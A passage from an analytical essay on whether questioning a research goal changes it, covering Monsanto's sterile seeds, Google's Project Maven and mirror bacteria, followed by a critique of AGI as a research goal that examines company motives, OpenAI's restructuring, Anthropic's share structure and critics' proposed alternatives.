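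On 4 October Monsanto's chief executive, Robert Shapiro, promised not to sell seeds of this kind. Vidal (1999) reported in the *Guardian* that the company would stop researching the technology, but *Open Letter From Monsanto CEO Robert B. Shapiro To Rockefeller Foundation President* (Shapiro, 1999) made no promise about research. Shapiro also defended the technology's purpose, saying that companies needed a return on their spending on new crops. Monsanto held patents on another method, which would switch off the valuable trait and leave the seed fertile. It was not investing in that method but did not rule out using it later. The company gave up one method but kept its goal, since it could still use patents and contracts to stop farmers from saving seed.

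Conway's speech was one of several pressures on Monsanto. The company's shares had fallen 35% in a year when the American market rose 30%. India and Zimbabwe had effectively banned the technology, and a rival, AstraZeneca, had said it would not sell its own version. Graham, in *Learning from the "Terminator" debacle*, adds that Monsanto risked scaring off possible foreign partners, but still thinks Conway's rebuke mattered most.

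Monsanto also gave up little by making the promise. It did not yet own the technology, which was at least five years from the market and might never have worked on a farm, so it could well have failed without any protest. But Vidal reports that Monsanto had no intention of backing down in July, so the criticism probably settled the matter years before the technology might have failed on its own.

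Campaigners kept watching Monsanto closely. GMWatch's *Monsanto promotes terminator seed technology* reported in 2003 that a Monsanto employee had helped write an industry paper in favour of sterile seeds. By 2005 the company's website described the pledge as covering "food crops", and in letters published by ETC Group (2006) a campaigner complained that this left out other crops. The complaint was fair, because in 2007 Monsanto bought Delta & Pine Land, whose main business was cotton. Even so, nobody appears to have sold sterile seeds of this kind. Governments helped keep them off the market, since in 2000 the members of the United Nations biodiversity convention recommended against approving even field trials until scientists knew more.

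### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to develop software that could pick out vehicles, people and other objects in video from drones. Google quietly took on part of the work. When its employees found out, more than 3,000 of them signed a letter telling the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that "Google should not be in the business of war". About a dozen resigned.

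The people who signed the letter objected mainly to the software's purpose. Google had said that the software was not for offensive use and only flagged images for people to check. Many of the signers would not have wanted to build it even if it had worked perfectly. The signers also warned that the contract would damage Google's reputation and make hiring harder.

In June 2018 Google told staff it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. The head of its cloud business reportedly explained that the backlash had been terrible for the company. A week later Pichai published a set of principles that ruled out AI for weapons but allowed other work for the military. Before the protest, Google's sales staff had hoped the contract, worth about $9 million, would grow many times larger. The company would very probably have renewed it if its employees had not objected.

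The employees changed what Google did, but the Pentagon still wanted the software and had other suppliers. Palantir, a data analysis company, took a leading role in Maven. Google kept looking for military customers, and in 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion. In February 2025 it dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons. Two of its executives justified the new principles partly by citing global competition in AI and saying democracies should lead in AI. That July the Pentagon awarded Google and three other AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each.

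Google's withdrawal from Project Maven lasted, but its wider commitment depended on how much trouble employees could cause. In 2018 the company was competing hard for a small number of AI specialists, many of whom disliked military work. By 2025 it had cut thousands of jobs, and its main rivals were also selling to the Pentagon. Nobody outside the company can say how much each of these changes mattered.

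### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Some biologists hoped to build one because they were curious about how life works and because it could produce mirror-image drugs, which the body breaks down slowly.

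In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against making mirror bacteria. Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might miss a mirror version, and the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it. It might therefore spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. The scientists said that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence showed that they would be safe, and that funders should not support attempts to do so. George Church and Drew Endy, who had been on opposite sides over the human genome, both signed. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had stopped working towards a mirror cell, also signed.

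These scientists gave up the goal of making a mirror bacterium mainly because of the risk. Nobody had accused them of working for the wrong people, and they still thought the science was interesting. Adamala and others would presumably have kept going if they had not examined the danger, though a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, according to the article. No laboratory has announced that it has taken up the goal since, but a secret project would be hard to detect.

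The purpose of the research did play a smaller part in the decision. Chemists can make many mirror-image molecules without a living mirror cell, and the 38 scientists wanted that work to continue. Giving up the bacterium therefore meant losing few medical benefits. Some chemists worry that funders will also block harmless research.

Risk was also a better basis for agreement than purpose had been in the other cases. Google's employees did not want the Pentagon to have what it gained from Maven, so the Pentagon continued without them. An escaped mirror bacterium could harm everyone, including its makers, and a rival would gain little by continuing the research. But danger alone does not stop a program. Governments pursued the atomic bomb despite its danger because they believed it gave them an advantage over their enemies.

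### Seven cases compared

The table applies the four questions to these cases, to the nanomedicine call that EPSRC opened after its public dialogue, and to SPICE. The fourth column is the least certain because it describes events that did not happen.

| Case | What changed | Main cause | What would have happened anyway | Later or elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1944–45 | Nothing in the program; one scientist changed his goal | Purpose, for Rotblat | The same | The work never stopped |
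| MIT's Instrumentation Laboratory, 1969–73 | Paperwork: a new owner | Purpose at first, then disruption and lack of civilian money | MIT would probably have kept the laboratory | Missile work continued without a break |
| Sterile seeds, 1999 | Method; the goal of protecting seed income remained | Purpose, acting through reputation and money | Unclear: the technology might have failed | No known sales; other ways of protecting seed income continued |
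| Project Maven, 2018 | Google's goal, but not the Pentagon's | Purpose, acting through staff and reputation | Google would very probably have renewed | Other companies took over, and Google later dropped its weapons pledge |
| Mirror bacteria, from 2024 | Goal | Risk | Slow progress towards a mirror cell | No known resumption |
| Nanomedicine call, 2008 | Goal, slightly: the choice of themes | Purpose, alongside expert advice | Probably the same two themes | Theranostics could still win ordinary grants |
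| SPICE, 2011–12 | Method and pace: no balloon | Purpose, a patent and the lack of international rules | The balloon would probably have flown | Indoor work continued, and ARIA later funded outdoor projects |

Doubt about purpose did not permanently end a whole line of research by itself in any of the seven cases. Sterile seeds came closest, but falling share prices and government bans were also needed. Maven is the clearest case of doubt about purpose changing what an organisation did. The clearest change in a field was in the mirror bacteria case, though the concern there was mainly about risk.

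Questions that fall short of this demanding standard can still be useful. Google's employees may have cared mostly about what they themselves helped to build, and if so, their protest succeeded for a time. Someone who wanted the Pentagon to stop using AI on drone footage would have to call it a failure.

### When direction changed

The researchers or organisations that changed direction mostly did so early. Mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, sterile seeds were five years from the market, and EPSRC had not yet written its call. Google was further along, but its contract was small and it could leave by not renewing. At Los Alamos, by contrast, the government had spent most of about $2 billion and was months from a working bomb. Groves thought that anyone who held back from using it would spoil everything, including the reputations of those who had authorised the work.

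Control of the money also mattered. The Fluid Mechanics Laboratory could write different proposals, Adamala could choose not to pursue the mirror cell, and EPSRC could decide what its call would cover. MIT had authority over the Instrumentation Laboratory but relied on the Defense Department to pay for it, and when the two disagreed about what the laboratory was for, MIT had to give way. Google's employees controlled no budget, but the company depended on their work. Rotblat could withdraw only his own labour, which the project did not need.

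An alternative helps if it gives researchers something else to do. The fluid mechanics group could study smog, and chemists could make mirror molecules without mirror cells. Monsanto could earn money from seed through patents and contracts instead. But a sponsor may have alternatives too. The Pentagon could hire Palantir instead of Google, and General Electric and Raytheon could have continued MIT's research on warheads. A critic who wants to end a line of research, and not just move it, needs to find out whether the sponsor can easily replace the people who leave.

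These conditions suggest that the questions may have worked only where commitment was already weak, since people changed direction mostly when they had little to lose. That is probably true of sterile seeds. It fits Adamala less well, since she gave up an ambition of her own. The pattern is also a practical reason to ask early, while changing course is still easy.

### The cases that leave no record

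Seven cases are too few to show how often questions about purpose work, and these seven are not a representative sample. Most are famous because of a conflict. Protests, resignations and cancelled experiments leave records in petitions, news reports and archives, but a quiet conversation that leads someone to choose a different project usually leaves none.

The Fluid Mechanics Laboratory changed direction before the protests, without a strike or a panel, and the change nearly went unrecorded. The details survive because Probstein spoke at a public event whose organisers published the talks. Bridger also reports that the official who oversaw MIT's two special laboratories told the panel that the laboratories had already refused work on chemical and biological weapons and on intelligence. Those refusals prompted no marches, but they may have kept more military research out of MIT than the separation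 from Draper did. It is hard to tell without knowing who else took the contracts.

Missing cases of this kind make the questions look weaker than they are, but other gaps make them look stronger. A researcher who hears a doubt and carries on anyway seldom writes about it. Rotblat published his reasons for leaving Los Alamos only about forty years later, and a colleague who had the same doubts and stayed had even less reason to say so. Organisations also prefer to publicise their successes, as the University of Durham did with SPICE. Nobody knows which kind of gap is larger, so we can't conclude from the table that such questions usually fail, or that they usually have some effect.

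A funder could collect better evidence by listing every project whose team had to answer the questions, including those that nobody complained about, instead of starting with the famous outcomes. It would record what each team planned to do before answering, and someone outside the funder would compare those plans with the research five years later. The 41 proposals that Stanford's ethics panel reviewed in its first year are a start on such a list.

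To find out whether the questions caused any changes, the funder could put them to a randomly chosen half of its applicants and compare the two groups. Random selection matters because teams that welcome the questions may already be willing to change. The funder would also have to check whether abandoned work had moved to other organisations, because MIT's own records would show the missile research ending in 1973.

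## AGI as a research goal: the reasons given and who gains

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a contested term for AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual work, is now among the most expensive research goals in history. A few companies chose this goal and have pursued it mostly with private money, so no research council ever decided whether the work should proceed. The companies have published their reasons, and much that those reasons leave out became public in 2026 through a lawsuit against OpenAI and through Anthropic's stock market listing.

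### How AGI became the goal

In 1955 John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed a summer of research on whether a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. Most of their successors worked on narrower problems. In the early 2000s a few researchers who still pursued the original goal began to call it AGI, and one of them, Shane Legg, helped found DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others started OpenAI the next year, and some of OpenAI's staff left and founded Anthropic in 2021. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced in January 2024 that his company was also trying to build general intelligence.

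Definitions of AGI differ, and some people use other terms. OpenAI defined AGI in its 2018 charter, which *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a definition in *Levels of AGI* (2023), and the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, gave its own in 2024. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, avoids the term and described "powerful AI" instead in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Zuckerberg wrote about "personal superintelligence" in a public letter in 2025.

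| Who | What they are aiming at |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" |
| Google DeepMind researchers | A scale of levels; at "competent", a system does at least as well as the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks |
| Amodei | AI that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most relevant fields and can work alone on tasks for days or weeks |
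| Zuckerberg | AI beyond human intelligence that helps each person pursue their own aims, with no stated threshold |
| The commission | Systems at least as good as people in every area of thought |

A definition of AGI can settle part of the research's purpose before anyone discusses it. OpenAI's definition measures success by paid work, so a machine that did most jobs would count as AGI regardless of who gained financially. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, object that this reduces scientific and social questions to an economic measure. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest backer, apparently went further. The Information reported in December 2024 that the two companies had agreed to count AGI as achieved when OpenAI's systems could earn its early investors about $100 billion.

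Margaret Mitchell, one of the paper's co-authors, told Hendrix that because the term "AGI" is so vague, people in power can use it to push whatever technology they already want. That is a fair warning, but research on a vaguely defined subject can still be meaningful, as when biologists study life without an agreed definition of it. The problem is practical, because a company that never says what would count as AGI can't tell anyone when it has finished, or how much of the promised benefit depends on achieving it.

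### The reasons for building it

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Its charter says its main duty is to humanity and promises to avoid uses that would unduly concentrate power. The case for pursuing AGI is strong, because no single invention on an ordinary research agenda could bring such wide benefits. Nearly everything that has made life longer and easier came from people working things out, and skilled thinking is scarce and expensive. If machines made it cheap, a village without a doctor could have good medical advice, and a child without a decent school could have a tutor.

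"All of humanity" is no better than "society" as an answer to "who exactly benefits?" It includes everyone, so it doesn't help in choosing between a version of AGI that mainly helps poor patients and one that mainly helps shareholders. The wording also presupposes that AGI will arrive. Benefiting all of humanity is a reason to steer the technology well, but it is a reason to build it only with the further claim that AGI is worth having or is coming anyway.

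Google DeepMind gives a more specific reason. Its founders described a plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, said in 2025 that AI might help to end all disease, perhaps within about ten years. He has better grounds than most for such an ambitious claim. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of some 200 million proteins, which laboratories had been working out one at a time, and he and John Jumper shared a Nobel prize for it in 2024. The argument is that diseases are hard to cure because nobody can hold all of biology in their head, and that a general system could. The forecast has the merit of being testable. But AlphaFold is a specialised tool, so it is weak evidence that curing disease requires a general one.

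Meta's stated reason is individual empowerment. Zuckerberg's letter contrasts his aim with that of companies which, he says, want to direct superintelligence centrally and automate all valuable work. He wants to give each person an assistant to use for whatever they care about. This reason addresses who decides what the AI is for, which the other reasons mostly leave out. People have many different ideas of a good life, and a tool that each person can use for their own ends suits that better than a central plan. But Meta would own the tool. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes in a company that earns nearly all its money from advertising, and an assistant that knows what its user cares about would be very valuable to advertisers.

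Governments and their advisers also cite national advantage. They argue that a country with AGI could outclass its rivals in science, industry and war within a few years, and that it matters a great deal whether that country is a democracy. In 2024 the commission urged Congress to fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. In January 2025 the investor Masayoshi Son told President Trump at the White House to expect AGI within his term. The race is real, since DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, also names AGI as its goal.

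When executives argue for building AGI so that America gets it first, the intended beneficiary is one country. The same executives often promise that AGI will benefit all of humanity, which is hard to reconcile with that goal. Someone could argue that the whole world would be better off if America won, but people in most countries have had no chance to agree.

### Would someone else build it anyway?

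Unlike the other reasons, Anthropic's starts from the danger of AI. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, the company says the technology it is developing may be among the most dangerous in history, and calls this a "calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, "it's better to have safety-focused AI developers at the frontier" than to leave the lead to others. A company with leading models can study dangers that appear only in such models, show rivals that safety is affordable, and speak to governments with some authority. A group that stays out on principle can do little of this.

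Wellcome made much the same argument for the synthetic genome, and Hugh Hunt for the SPICE balloon. The argument is stronger for AI than for the genome, because several well-funded companies in America and China are building it, and if any one of them stopped, the others would go on.

The argument that AGI is "coming anyway" was weakest in 2015, when it probably did most to start the race. OpenAI was founded that year largely to keep Google's DeepMind from reaching AGI first, according to Fortune (2025), and planned to publish its technology so that no one company could control it. Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI because they wanted more attention to safety, and Musk founded xAI after falling out with OpenAI. Each company could point to an existing rival when it started, and then gave the others one more rival to point to. So AGI is partly "coming anyway" because capable people kept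 acting on the belief that it was. This does not prove that any of them chose wrongly, given what the others were doing.

The bet also requires Anthropic to behave differently from its rivals when that means giving something up, and its example to reduce the danger by more than the extra competition adds. There is some evidence that it does behave differently. In 2023 it published a policy that ties safeguards to what its models can do, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable policies within a year. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the company's filing to sell shares, the commentator Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. But a month later, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated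 in December that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

That estimate could be read as a criticism of Anthropic, but it also supports part of the company's case, because it shows how little one developer achieves by waiting alone. It does undermine the idea that having a careful company at the front makes much difference to the pace. The remaining hope is that rivals or governments will follow its example.

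Even in its strongest form, the argument is about who should build AGI and how, not why anyone should want it. Someone could accept every step and still think the world would be better off if nobody built AGI.

### OpenAI's mission and its money

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In its first announcement it promised to develop AI for humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and it kept that phrase in its tax filings for years. In the filing for 2024 it removed the phrase and the word "safely", and stated only that its mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Its charter had used the shorter wording since 2018, so the change may have been meant to make the filing match. The old phrase had been out of date since 2019, when OpenAI set up a for-profit arm to raise money.

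The changes in OpenAI's structure matter more than the changes in wording. Under the 2019 arrangement, the first investors could earn at most a hundred times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. If AGI produced enormous wealth, most of it would therefore belong to a charity with a duty to humanity. In October 2025 OpenAI turned the business into a public benefit corporation and ended the cap. The nonprofit kept the right to appoint the directors and received about 26% of the shares, with a claim to more if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Defenders of the change argue that a quarter of OpenAI may be worth far more than all of a company that could not raise funds. But if OpenAI is very successful, the public's share will now be much smaller than the company first promised.

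Musk, who had given about $38 million, sued, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying the charity's purpose and enriching themselves. The most revealing evidence was private notes that Brockman wrote in 2017, while the founders were arguing about who would control a for-profit OpenAI. *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes him asking himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" After he and Altman assured Musk at a meeting that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, Brockman wrote that this would be a lie if they changed the structure three months later. He also wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions", but that he did not see how to do it without a nasty fight.

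In January 2026 the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, sent the claims of fraud and breach of charitable trust to trial (MLex, *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion*, 2026). She held that a jury might take the notes as a sign that Brockman meant to deceive (order reproduced in part by ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026). Brockman told the jury that he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit (Yuan, *Personal diary of OpenAI’s Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*, 2026).

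Musk's motives were also mixed. He had wanted control of OpenAI, and by the time he sued he owned a competitor. In an earlier ruling, the judge pointed to evidence that he had once considered making OpenAI a for-profit company himself, and she called whether a charitable trust existed "a toss-up" (Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*).

The three-week trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI ended without a decision on whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission. On 18 May 2026, nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (2026). Musk's lawyer promised an appeal.

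Brockman's notes are unusually good evidence because people rarely write down what they hope to earn from a project they publicly describe as a gift to humanity. But they are one man's thoughts during a quarrel, and wanting a billion dollars is compatible with believing in the mission, just as a financial interest in DNA synthesis did not make anyone's views on the human genome false. The notes do show that the founders discussed their plans differently in private than in public, and that Brockman had personal wealth in mind, among other things, when he thought about the structure.

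Sam Brunson, a law professor, told Roytburg that donors generally can't sue when a charity changes course, unless someone lied to get the donation. OpenAI's intended beneficiaries, all of humanity, can't sue either. The attorneys general of Delaware and California represented the public instead, and negotiated conditions before OpenAI restructured in 2025.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long term. On 20 November 2026 it finished selling shares to the public at $83 each. This sale and a private one to seven chip and cloud companies, including Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, totalled about $119.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026).

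The new owners have almost no say. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that a single special share carries 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything, and that the seven co-founders hold it together through a company of their own. If most of them can't agree how to use it, it is voted the same way as the public's shares. It lapses once that company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. Another share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect a majority of the board. In October 2026 the trustees were the head of a health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist.

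Neither special share carries any right to money. This structure protects the mission from shareholders who want higher profits and less caution, but much less from the founders themselves. On Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Whether Anthropic keeps to its purpose therefore depends largely on its seven founders.

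As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' interests with its mission (Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026)). It is registered in Delaware, where only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over that balance. A member of the public harmed by the company could sue on other grounds, but not for its failure to consider humanity's interests.

Anthropic's founders would each keep about $4 billion in shares after their gifts. Each holds about 240 million shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83, and has pledged to give away 80% of them. Anthropic has also put about 847 million shares, or about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund. Those shares were worth around $70 billion at the offer price. These commitments are larger and more definite than most companies make, but they also tie the public's benefit to Anthropic's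 share price, so anything that slows the company down makes the gifts worth less.

Anthropic's spending commitments also give it a financial reason to pursue AGI. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports from the filing that the company has signed leases for $417 billion of future computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. According to him, the core of the business plan is to have AI build better AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Anthropic entered the race to make it safer, but now has to keep winning it to pay its bills. By his count, it had about $131 billion in hand before the sale, so it could afford some delay, but its commitments would make it hard to conclude that AGI was a mistake.

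In the same filing, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic still played down the danger to sound like a normal company. Lawyers write securities filings to prevent lawsuits, so a filing is weak evidence of what a company sincerely believes, though it is a good guide to the company's obligations.

### Who has gained so far

Some of the promised benefits have already arrived. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) describes the work and a dispute over credit. In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to do since 1859. These results show that such systems can do original work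 at the highest level. The immediate beneficiaries are mathematicians, some of whom now wonder what will be left for them to do.

Medicine is further behind. On 9 September, Insilico Medicine gave the first dose in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that the company found with AI (Insilico Medicine, September 2026, in *Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*). The lead investigator expects approval in three to four years if the trial goes well. This case passes the test of naming who benefits, because the patients have a specific disease with few good treatments.

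Falling prices have helped the largest number of people. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given score on a test falls about 13-fold a year. Answering a question at the level of a doctoral student cost about 30 cents in January 2025 and a small fraction of a cent 18 months later. More than a billion people use AI, many without paying.

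The profits have gone to fewer people and companies. Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, earned $65.3 billion in one quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct* (November 2026). The developers' founders and early investors have become very rich on paper. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, only 37% of the companies that buy AI reported any effect on operating profit.

The effect on workers is unclear. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026) that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people in France had also fallen more in exposed occupations, though total employment there had not noticeably dropped. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had cut hiring. AI may already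 be hurting young workers' job prospects, but nobody has shown the mass unemployment that some definitions of AGI seem to imply.

### Useful AI and AGI

Several of these benefits are reasons to build and share useful AI, but they don't require AGI, a machine that outperforms people at most paid work. Insilico looked for a drug with tools made for that purpose. Falling prices give more people access to abilities that AI already has, and would keep doing good for years even if no company ever trained a more capable model.

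The mathematical results are harder to separate from the pursuit of AGI. Companies trained general models, which turned out to be able to solve problems in fluids, geometry and computer science as well as write software. This is the best evidence for pursuing generality, because a funder who had asked in 2020 for a list of useful special-purpose tools would have missed most of these uses. Cheap models also depend in large part on expensive ones, since developers often train small models on the output of large ones. Someone who wanted only the useful products might still need some of the research aimed at AGI.

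But besides generality, OpenAI's definition requires a high degree of autonomy and better performance than people at most economically valuable work. A general system could provide much of the benefit without either, by helping doctors or mathematicians who check its results. The companies therefore need a separate reason for wanting systems that act alone and replace most workers, which the theorems do not provide. Speed is probably the strongest candidate, since people who check every step would slow research on diseases that kill millions each year, and profit is another. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues complain that developers use the flexibility of general tools to put off deciding what the tools are for, and this matters most when the tools act alone.

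### Which answers can anyone check?

The companies' claims vary a good deal in how far outsiders can test them.

| Question | How anyone could check |
|---|---|
| Can AI outperform people at most paid work? | Give it the work and compare the results |
| Will AI end a given disease? | Clinical trials and death rates, over years |
| Will the public get a share of the money? | Follow the founders' gifts, the funds and the nonprofit's stake |
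| Does a careful developer change what rivals do? | Partly, by comparing rivals' policies before and after |
| Would AGI have come without these companies? | Nobody can rerun the years since 2010 |
| What do the founders really want? | Private records help, but rarely settle it |
| Should machines do most of the world's work? | No measurement can decide this |

The last question most needs second-order reflection, and the people who do the work have the best claim to answer it. The companies have consulted the public on some matters, such as how their models should behave, but they had already chosen the goal.

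The companies pursuing AGI have also said little about what would make them give up the goal. OpenAI promises in its charter to stop competing with a careful, well-intentioned project that comes close to AGI first and to start assisting it, but that would only change who builds AGI. Anthropic came closer in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), where it wrote that if safety turned out to be close to impossible, its role would be to collect the evidence and warn others so that they could prevent dangerous AI. It did not say how much evidence this would take.

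## AGI as a research goal: alternatives, objections and effects

In their published reasons for building AGI, the companies say little about what else the same money and talent could achieve. Their critics have proposed several other goals for the field, and in October 2025 some also called for a ban on pursuing the most ambitious version of the existing goal. The companies slowed down several times in 2026, but slowing down does not require a company to change its goal.

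### Six traps

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 16 researchers from universities, companies and nonprofits, list six "traps" in setting research goals. They think all six existed before the current enthusiasm for AGI, and that this enthusiasm makes each one worse. Eryk Salvaggio, one of the 16, retold the argument for policymakers in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (2025), the source of some of the examples below.

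- Illusion of consensus: people use the same term and wrongly assume that they share a goal. In one interview, the journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser, began with AI that does basically anything a person can do at a computer, only better. They ended with systems that can replace people in mentally demanding jobs, which Salvaggio says could describe a calculator.
- Bad science: a vague target makes it hard to prove anyone wrong. One team took its model's ability to link objects to a wider visual scene as evidence of "imagination", a word that means much more than that when people use it of each other.
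- Presumed neutrality: researchers treat a choice about values as a technical one. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of "universal intelligence", which adds up how well a system achieves goals in every environment that a computer could simulate and gives simpler environments more weight. Nobody who uses it has to say which goals are worth achieving.
- Goal lottery: luck or money decides what people work on. Neural networks returned to favour in the 2010s partly because the available chips happened to suit them. Earlier, most of the industry had bet on expert systems, which follow rules that specialists write.
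- Generality debt: people rely on a flexible tool to put off a hard decision. Salvaggio mentions experts who accept rising energy use now in the hope that AGI will explain how to solve the climate crisis.
- Exclusion: the people whom a goal affects have no part in setting it. Labour unions have had little say in AGI, although most versions of it would transform work.

These examples show that the traps exist, but not that pursuing AGI makes them worse. Researchers with narrow goals also chase high scores on standard tests and forget to consult the people who will use their work. Testing whether AGI adds to the problem would require comparing teams that pursue it with similar teams that don't. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues were writing a position paper and did not attempt this. The history of neural networks also partly weakens their argument, because the approach that benefited from luck turned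 out to work.

"Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research" makes three recommendations. Researchers should state specific goals, so that outsiders can judge whether a goal is worthwhile and whether anyone has reached it. The field should pursue many goals at once and divide computing power more evenly between them. More people should help to choose the goals, including users, experts from other subjects and the workers who label training data.

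Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that a field sometimes needs a single goal, as in the response to climate change. For AI researchers who insist on having one, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. That goal is about as vague as OpenAI's promise to benefit all of humanity, and it falls well short of their own first recommendation. They do say how to test it, which is to find out whether a system meets the needs of particular people, such as patients.

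### The case for a general goal

Some defenders of AGI would keep the goal and define it better. Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind attempted this by proposing a scale of levels. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that such work might avoid some of the traps, but they still object to the term because people can attach any hope or fear to it.

A better defence is that generality is useful. Klotz (2026) makes this case in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* before criticising it, and calls general intelligence a "meta-capability", an ability that helps its owner acquire others. A machine with it could be useful for problems that nobody had in mind when they built it.

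The history of AI offers some support. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that researchers working on chess, Go, speech and vision kept building human expertise into their programs, and that general methods with more computing power kept beating those programs. General models have also beaten specialised ones. In 2023 Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* that GPT-4, with carefully designed prompts and no extra medical training, scored higher on medical exam questions than Med-PaLM 2, which Google had tuned for medicine. The mathematical proofs of 2026, which came from general models, are stronger evidence.

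This evidence has made the critics' case harder to defend than it was in early 2025. But neither Sutton's argument nor Nori and colleagues' study supports the autonomy in OpenAI's definition. Sutton was praising general methods, which can produce a machine that only plays Go, and Nori and colleagues tested a model that answered questions when asked.

Defenders also say that a shared goal organises effort. Thousands of engineers have to agree on what to build next, and many researchers want one large vision for their field. Salvaggio replies that the world already has plenty of ambitious problems. A shared goal also doesn't have to be AGI. Since 1994 biologists have run a regular contest in which teams predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. The contest gave the field a common target and, unlike AGI, an agreed way to measure progress. AlphaFold's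 success there in 2020 convinced many biologists that the method worked.

Klotz's own objection is that general intelligence may not be good for a species in the long run. Horseshoe crabs have lasted for more than 450 million years without it, whereas humans have existed for about 300,000 years and can already destroy themselves. By this argument, even an AGI that did what people wanted would carry the same danger. But the argument compares one species with whole families of species, and it picks families that survived when a great many others died out. Few people would also give up medicine and music to improve humanity's chances of lasting as long as horseshoe crabs. The argument is still a fair reminder that power over the world is different from safety in it, and Klotz does not conclude that AI research should stop.

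### What AI researchers said they wanted

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a report on the future of the field together with a survey of 475 people. Asked about priorities, 77% preferred "designing AI systems with an acceptable risk-benefit profile" to "the direct pursuit of AGI", which 23% chose. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* quotes this result, which is the one critics of AGI cite most often. About 67% of respondents worked in universities and 19% in companies. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 53% were in North America.

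The 77% is weaker evidence than it looks. Respondents could choose which of the report's themes to answer questions on, and only 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a body (AAAI, 2025). If a similar share answered the questions on AGI, the 77% would be about 113 people, most of them probably with a particular interest in the subject. The two answers are also compatible. A researcher at Google DeepMind could want AGI very much and still put an acceptable balance of risk and benefit first.

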